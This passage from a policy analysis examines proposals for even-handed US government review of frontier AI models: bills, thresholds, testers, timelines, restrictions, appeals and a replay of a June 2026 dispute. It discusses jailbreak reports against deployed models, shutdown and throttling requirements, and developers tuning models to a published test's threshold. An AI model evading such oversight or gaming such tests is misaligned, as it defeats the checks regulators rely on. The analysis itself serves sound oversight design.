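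European restrictions would probably spread less widely. The Commission's power applies to the EU market, and a company can block users by country far more easily than by nationality. A model withdrawn in France could stay on sale in Britain and the United States.

Chinese limits on open weights would affect foreign testers most directly. AISI and CAISI now rely on published weights to test Chinese models. Under Chen's plan, they would no longer get the weights of the most sensitive models, which they would most want to examine. The limits would also hurt foreign developers who build on Chinese models. Singapore's national AI programme has built a model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Cheung and Wang count more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face. Those models would keep working, but their users might never get a successor.

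The Chinese government also fears being cut off from AI services. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese legal scholars who argue that users are safe from a provider stopping its service only if they hold the model's weights. The scholars published in June 2026, the month Anthropic's customers abroad lost access to Fable 5 overnight.

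## What rules would make review treat developers alike?

Officials in the United States can treat two developers differently when they decide which models to cover, what starts a review, who tests the model, how long testing takes, what restriction follows, what the public learns and who hears an appeal. A written rule for each decision would leave less room for favouritism. Congress had enacted no such rule by early December 2026, though many had been proposed.

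### The plans and bills

The plans that OpenAI and Anthropic published in June differed most over whether the government could stop a release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that OpenAI's plan would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release but give it no power to block them. Eight days later, Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Two days after that, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although no such regime was in place.

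Amodei added to the plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He now wants legislation to cover risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators placed inside companies, limits on using AI to build stronger AI, and the overall pace of development. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) also calls for mandatory government testing before release, so at least three large developers now accept such testing in some form.

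Outside the industry, Rasser wants Congress to create an independent agency to test models and a separate, narrow emergency power to act on the agency's findings. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, borrows from the rules for nuclear material and dangerous germs. It would sort models into published hazard levels and station federal examiners inside the leading companies.

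*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that there were dozens of AI bills in Congress by September. The table lists the bills most directly related to review, as described in *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), and *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

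| Measure | Main provisions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Duties that vary with the developer's size; private verifiers; emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Developers must be able to throttle, suspend or shut down advanced models | Introduced in the House in late July 2026 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (Moran) | Developers report dangerous capabilities, breaches and incidents within seven days | Introduced in the House by early August 2026 |
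| Senate negotiators' draft | A duty of care for AI companies; power to block unsafe models; override of state AI laws | Draft in September 2026 |
| Sanders bill | Permanent ban on artificial superintelligence; a Department of Artificial Intelligence | Unveiled on 23 September 2026 |

Stanton (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, that federal legislation had largely stalled but might move once Democrats took control of Congress in January. Bills not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

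### Which models to cover

Developers can easily check in advance whether a model exceeds a threshold based on computing power. *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* suggests basic reporting for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and full transparency reports above 10²⁶. It would let an agency adjust both figures. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also uses 10²⁶.

That figure already misses important models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The problem gets worse as training methods improve. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computing as the year before to reach the same level of ability. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about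 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below even the European threshold. If the agency lowered its figure to keep up, the review would cover more and more harmless models.

A capability threshold tracks the danger more closely, but nobody knows whether a model crosses it until someone tests the model, and the wrong model can cross it by chance. The Future of Life Institute has proposed several thresholds, any one of which would bring a model under scrutiny. Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring developers to notify the government of any model that used a large amount of computing power or scored high on a public screening test. A fuller capability test would then determine whether the model needed a review. Mistakes at the first stage would matter less, because the developer of a harmless model would lose only the time needed for a short test.

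The FRONTIER Act instead varies a developer's duties with its size. This spares small companies some expense, but two developers with equally dangerous models could face different duties. The reason for the difference would at least be public and apply to every company of the same size, unlike the reason for the June restrictions.

Microsoft would require government testing for "frontier-defining" models. If officials interpret that phrase to cover only the first model to reach a new level of ability, the leading developer has to wait for a review, but a rival that catches up a month later does not. Officials could defend exempting the rival only if the first model were already on sale. A fairer rule would cover every model above a stated level of ability until officials publicly raised that level.

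### What starts a review

In June the government acted after Amazon's chief executive spoke to the Treasury Secretary. Sexton, of the think tank Third Way, asks whether a similar call about a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would have led to a similar order. Rasser says outcomes should not depend on which chief executive has which secretary's phone number.

Routine review of every covered model would make outside reports of flaws less important but would not replace them, since Amazon found its jailbreak after the government had tested Fable 5. A law could therefore require a single office to receive all reports, log them and pass them to the developer concerned. Anyone who reported a flaw would have to supply the prompts and disclose any commercial interest. The office would then try the same technique on every covered model, not just the one in the report.

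The pending bills would write some reporting deadlines into law. Under the FRONTIER Act, a private verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report incidents to the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones. These deadlines would apply equally to everyone, but they depend on developers admitting to problems that might prevent a launch.

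### Protection for developers that report dangers

A law can give developers less reason to stay silent by making restrictions less burdensome for those that come forward or by making the consequences of concealment more severe.

In the earlier hypothetical case where silence was cheaper, disclosure had an expected net cost of $50 million and silence $35 million. Disclosure would become cheaper if the law cut the cost of a restriction from $500 million to less than $425 million for developers that reported promptly. That 15% cut is small enough that a short time limit on restrictions might achieve it by itself. Alternatively, the law could raise the penalty for concealment from $100 million to more than $250 million.

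The protection would have to be limited, because if reporting a danger made a company immune from restriction, it could report its most dangerous model and release it the next day. A more sensible law would give developers time to fix the problem before any restriction took effect, except in an emergency, and would bar officials from treating the report itself as misconduct. Some advocates of private oversight would also shield participating developers from lawsuits over what users do with their models. But according to Khan, OpenAI's June plan includes liability for severe harms and no blanket safe harbour, though it leaves the details to others.

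*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes civil liability for defence contractors that knowingly conceal serious risks. The Future of Life Institute wants stronger whistleblower protections, which would help because employees often know about a danger long before any tester does.

### Who does the testing

CAISI has the most experience but is small. Rasser puts its staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, and cites an estimate that a properly equipped office would need $84 million a year. Sexton asks for at least $100 million. CAISI's independence is also in doubt, because by November its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

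Rasser accepts that CAISI is politically exposed and sees this as a reason to rebuild it by statute. Its leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms, and Congress would fund it directly so it would not depend on developers' fees. Staff would have to wait before taking jobs in the industry. The Government Accountability Office would audit the agency, and its mandate would expire unless Congress renewed it.

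The FRONTIER Act relies on private companies called independent verification organisations, which the government would license and developers would pay. Private verifiers might be faster than a government agency and less exposed to pressure from the White House. But a verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and Sexton points out that the Commerce Secretary would still make the final decision in an emergency. The bill also doesn't require anyone to judge before release whether a model should be blocked. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would start with government examiners and bring in private verifiers only once the market was strong enough to resist capture. Khan notes that with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

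A third possibility is for research centres that already work for the government to check the NSA's standards and results. The Federation of American Scientists suggests organisations such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The checks would help to catch technical errors, but they are less convincing as protection against political pressure, because these centres work under Pentagon contracts and the Pentagon is still fighting Anthropic in court.

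Evaluators placed inside companies could follow a model through training instead of first seeing it a month before launch. The unsigned November framework would give federal examiners full access to facilities and models, but confine them to national security and keep them out of content moderation and business decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI have already let in private evaluators, on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot veto reports by staff of the nonprofit METR but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) lets the company redact confidential material and ask for a delay in publication. If officials relied on such reports, the company that allowed more candid ones could be at a disadvantage. A statute could set the same terms for every company and rotate examiners between them, so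 that no examiner became too close to one developer.

### How long a review may take

Rasser proposes a mandatory 30-day review before release. He argues that it would add little delay because most of it could run alongside the testing developers already do. This seems realistic for a model that changes little in the month before release. But a developer that is still adjusting its safeguards may have to either show officials an unfinished product or postpone the launch.

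Congress would also have to decide what happens if testers miss the deadline. OpenAI's plan would let the developer release the model anyway. Suppose the government can run two 30-day reviews at once and five developers submit models on the same day. Two reviews finish on day 30, two on day 60 and one on day 90. If every model has to wait for its results, the last developer waits 60 days longer than the first for reasons unrelated to its model. If every model can go on sale after 30 days, three will be sold untested. However the statute is worded, treating the five alike takes more testers, which is why the argument over CAISI's budget matters so much.

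Other critics think a brief check before launch comes too late, however well the government staffs it. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for models to be examined during development as well, with mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards. Amodei's November plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would address a danger inside the company that a review before public release can miss entirely. A longer wait would also hurt the leading developer more, so it would be especially important to apply it to every developer at the same level of capability.

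### What restrictions officials may impose

Rasser proposes a series of steps to replace the choice between doing nothing and withdrawing a model. For a narrow jailbreak, the developer would have to patch the model and monitor its use. If the model gave moderate help to attackers, the developer could release it only with narrower access and more detailed logs. If a model were highly dangerous and people could bypass its safeguards, the government would restrict it until the developer fixed the safeguards. Emergency orders would be for acute threats to national security. The government would bear the burden of proof throughout, and an order would lapse if officials missed their deadlines.

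The hazard levels in the unsigned November framework would serve a similar purpose. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish them within six months, along with the safeguards required at each level. Models at the same level would then need the same safeguards, whoever made them. Officials could still disagree about a model's level, but they would be judging it against published criteria.

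These steps are useful only if a developer can carry them out. The AI Kill Switch Act would make partial restrictions easier to impose by requiring frontier companies to maintain the technical means to throttle or suspend a model as well as shut it down. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that the bill was inspired by science fiction and would make bad policy. A more practical problem is that developers cannot throttle copies of a model that other people have downloaded, so the requirement might amount to a ban on publishing the weights of frontier models. Exempting open-weight models would avoid this, but it would leave out the models that are hardest to control.

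### What to publish

Developers can train a model to pass a published test or to score just below its threshold, but if the test is secret, outsiders can't check that every developer's model was given the same one.

Officials could help make review more even by publishing its rules while keeping the test questions secret. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the work an organisation does. Rasser would require an unclassified version of every finding. Officials could also publish their testing conditions, including how many tokens a model may use and whether its safeguards are on, without revealing any tasks.

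For the tasks, an agency could use the method Anthropic used in April for software flaws it could not yet reveal. Before the first review, the agency would publish a cryptographic hash of the tasks and the pass mark. It would release the tasks when it retired them, so that anyone could check that officials had not changed them since publishing the hash. Hacking tests become too easy for models within months, so outsiders might not have to wait long. They would still need an auditor with security clearance to confirm that the agency had given every developer's model the same test under the same conditions.

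Developers' own reports raise a similar problem, because a company that disclosed its weaknesses would look more dangerous than one that redacted them. Khan warns that OpenAI's plan would let a company write its safety report and decide what to leave out to protect security or trade secrets. She suggests that developers file a full version with a regulator and that someone else settle disputes over redactions.

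### Who hears an appeal

ARI would make emergency orders subject to prompt judicial review, and the Center for American Progress would guarantee developers access to the courts. Mark and Scher (2025) describe restrictions on releasing an open model or giving access to a hosted one as a form of prior restraint. They also argue that Congress must authorize an agency to impose these restrictions, and that the agency must act quickly.

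A new right of appeal would do little if officials could avoid it by sending another export letter, since export law exempts such decisions from most judicial review. Perhaps the most important detail in the Center for American Progress's proposal is that it prevents this by applying its protections to any restriction on a model, whichever law officials use.

The court would also need a deadline for ruling. OpenAI's limited release lasted 13 days and the controls on Anthropic lasted 18, so a ruling after two months would have come too late for either company. A judge can examine classified evidence in private, but a developer that alleges unequal treatment also needs to know how its rivals' models performed. The developer's lawyers could see those results under a confidentiality order if they had security clearance.

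A congressional override would probably do less for fairness. It would check a president who abused the power, but members of Congress also favour some companies over others, and a large employer would win a vote more easily than a start-up.

### Objections from developers, free-market critics and advocates of resilience

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". His concern deserves an answer whatever Anthropic's motives are, because leading developers could shape the rules to suit themselves. OpenAI's plan would have CAISI develop its testing methods with the companies it tests, and Microsoft wants industry expertise involved from the start. Testers need that expertise, but if only today's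 leading developers provide it, the tests will probably suit their products. An agency could reduce this problem by inviting comments from any developer and publishing them.

Open-source developers and start-ups are more concerned about cost. Khan compares mandatory audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a small company reaches just as it is about to join the leaders. If compliance cost $5 million per model, it would take up 0.5% of a $1 billion development budget but 10% of a $50 million one. Identical rules can burden some companies much more than others. If taxpayers funded the tests, as Rasser proposes, the gap would shrink, though small companies would still have to pay for secure storage and staff to deal with the reviewers.

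State laws complicate this further. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a response from the free-market Cato Institute to Senator Maria Cantwell's plan for federal AI rules, argues that Congress should replace a costly patchwork of state laws with a single statute. ARI's coalition wants states to remain free to go further than Congress. A single standard would be cheaper to follow, particularly for small companies. But Khan warns that if Congress cancels state laws before CAISI has working methods, no functioning rules will apply to anyone for a time.

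In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the models' capabilities. Building resilience is attractive to anyone worried about favouritism, because helping a hospital patch its computers doesn't require officials to choose between developers. It also works against open-weight and foreign models that no American review can hold back. But a hospital that needs three months to update its systems gets little help from a resilience programme if a dangerous model comes out next week. Review and resilience are compatible, since a short delay is most useful when defenders use it to prepare.

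Finally, some scholars doubt that Congress knows enough to write detailed rules. Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, discuss the case for building governments' expertise and institutions before fixing substantive requirements. Winter and Bullock think that rules written too early may lock in mistakes. The main difficulty with using fixed rules to curb favouritism is that the more precisely a statute defines a dangerous model, the sooner the definition goes out of date. But if an agency can revise the definition whenever it likes, it can do so to catch or spare a particular company.

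Congress could write the review procedure into law and leave the technical standards flexible. A duty to give written reasons or test rival models doesn't become obsolete when models improve. The agency could update thresholds after public notice and comment, and apply each change only to models submitted later. It would still need an emergency exception, because a new kind of attack may emerge before a comment period ends.

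### The June dispute under a written procedure

A week after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) observed that there was no neutral way to settle the dispute. Suppose the law had already provided a neutral way to settle disputes over reported flaws in models on sale. The 72-hour and 30-day limits below follow Rasser's proposal, and the other details are illustrative.

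1. An evaluation agency gives the report to the developer at once. Within 72 hours it tries to reproduce the flaw, runs the same requests on rival models and issues a written finding.
2. If the flaw adds a serious danger, the agency may impose the narrowest limit that deals with it, for no more than 30 days.
3. An independent laboratory repeats the tests within 14 days. The limit ends if the results don't support the finding.
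4. The developer can ask a court to suspend the limit at any time.

Andy Jassy took Amazon's findings to Scott Bessent on Thursday 11 June, so the agency's finding would have been due on Sunday 14 June. Anthropic would have had three days to respond to a specific claim instead of 90 minutes for an unspecified one, and Fable 5 would have stayed online in the meantime.

The agency could have checked Anthropic's comparison with other models and tried Amazon's technique on unfamiliar software to see whether the technique exposed abilities that only Fable 5 had. If it did not, the right response would have been a patch and monitoring. Anthropic would still have had to build a new classifier, but its customers would have kept the model in the meantime.

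If the technique did expose those abilities, the agency could have imposed a limit on 14 June. The limit might not have required taking Fable 5 offline, because Anthropic already had a way to send risky requests to a weaker model and could have sent a wider range of requests there. The independent retest would have been due by 28 June. If it confirmed the danger, the limit could have lasted until 14 July, so a fair procedure could have restricted the model for two weeks longer than the actual controls did.

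Officials would have needed a separate finding for Mythos 5, since its approved users did not need a jailbreak. The evidence that a China-linked group had access might have had to stay secret, but the agency and a judge could have examined it. If they found the evidence sound, the narrowest remedy would have been to cut off the suspect organisation rather than every foreigner.

An attack could happen during the three-day wait. Suppose three days offline would have cost Anthropic and its customers $90 million, and an attack in that time would have caused $2 billion of damage. An immediate shutdown would then have been worthwhile if it removed more than a 4.5% chance of such an attack (90 ÷ 2,000). Officials who believed the NSA's reported conclusion might in good faith have put the chance higher, and Anthropic would have put it far lower. The law could allow an immediate suspension in such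 a case if officials wrote down their reasons and the suspension ended after 72 hours unless the agency's finding supported it.

The procedure would have covered the request to OpenAI two weeks later only if the law also applied to informal requests. Congress could require officials to put any request to delay or limit a release in writing, include their evidence and keep to the same time limits. Under that rule, OpenAI might still have agreed to a limited release, but it would have known what officials were worried about and when the restriction would end.

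The procedure also would not have removed the hostility between Anthropic and parts of the administration. Officials would still have had to decide what counted as a serious danger, and a president could have appointed an agency head who shared the Pentagon's view of the company. The comparison with rival models would have made a biased decision harder to defend, because officials would have had to explain in writing why the same result justified restricting one model but not another. But Anthropic could have used that explanation only if a judge was willing to question a national security decision within days.
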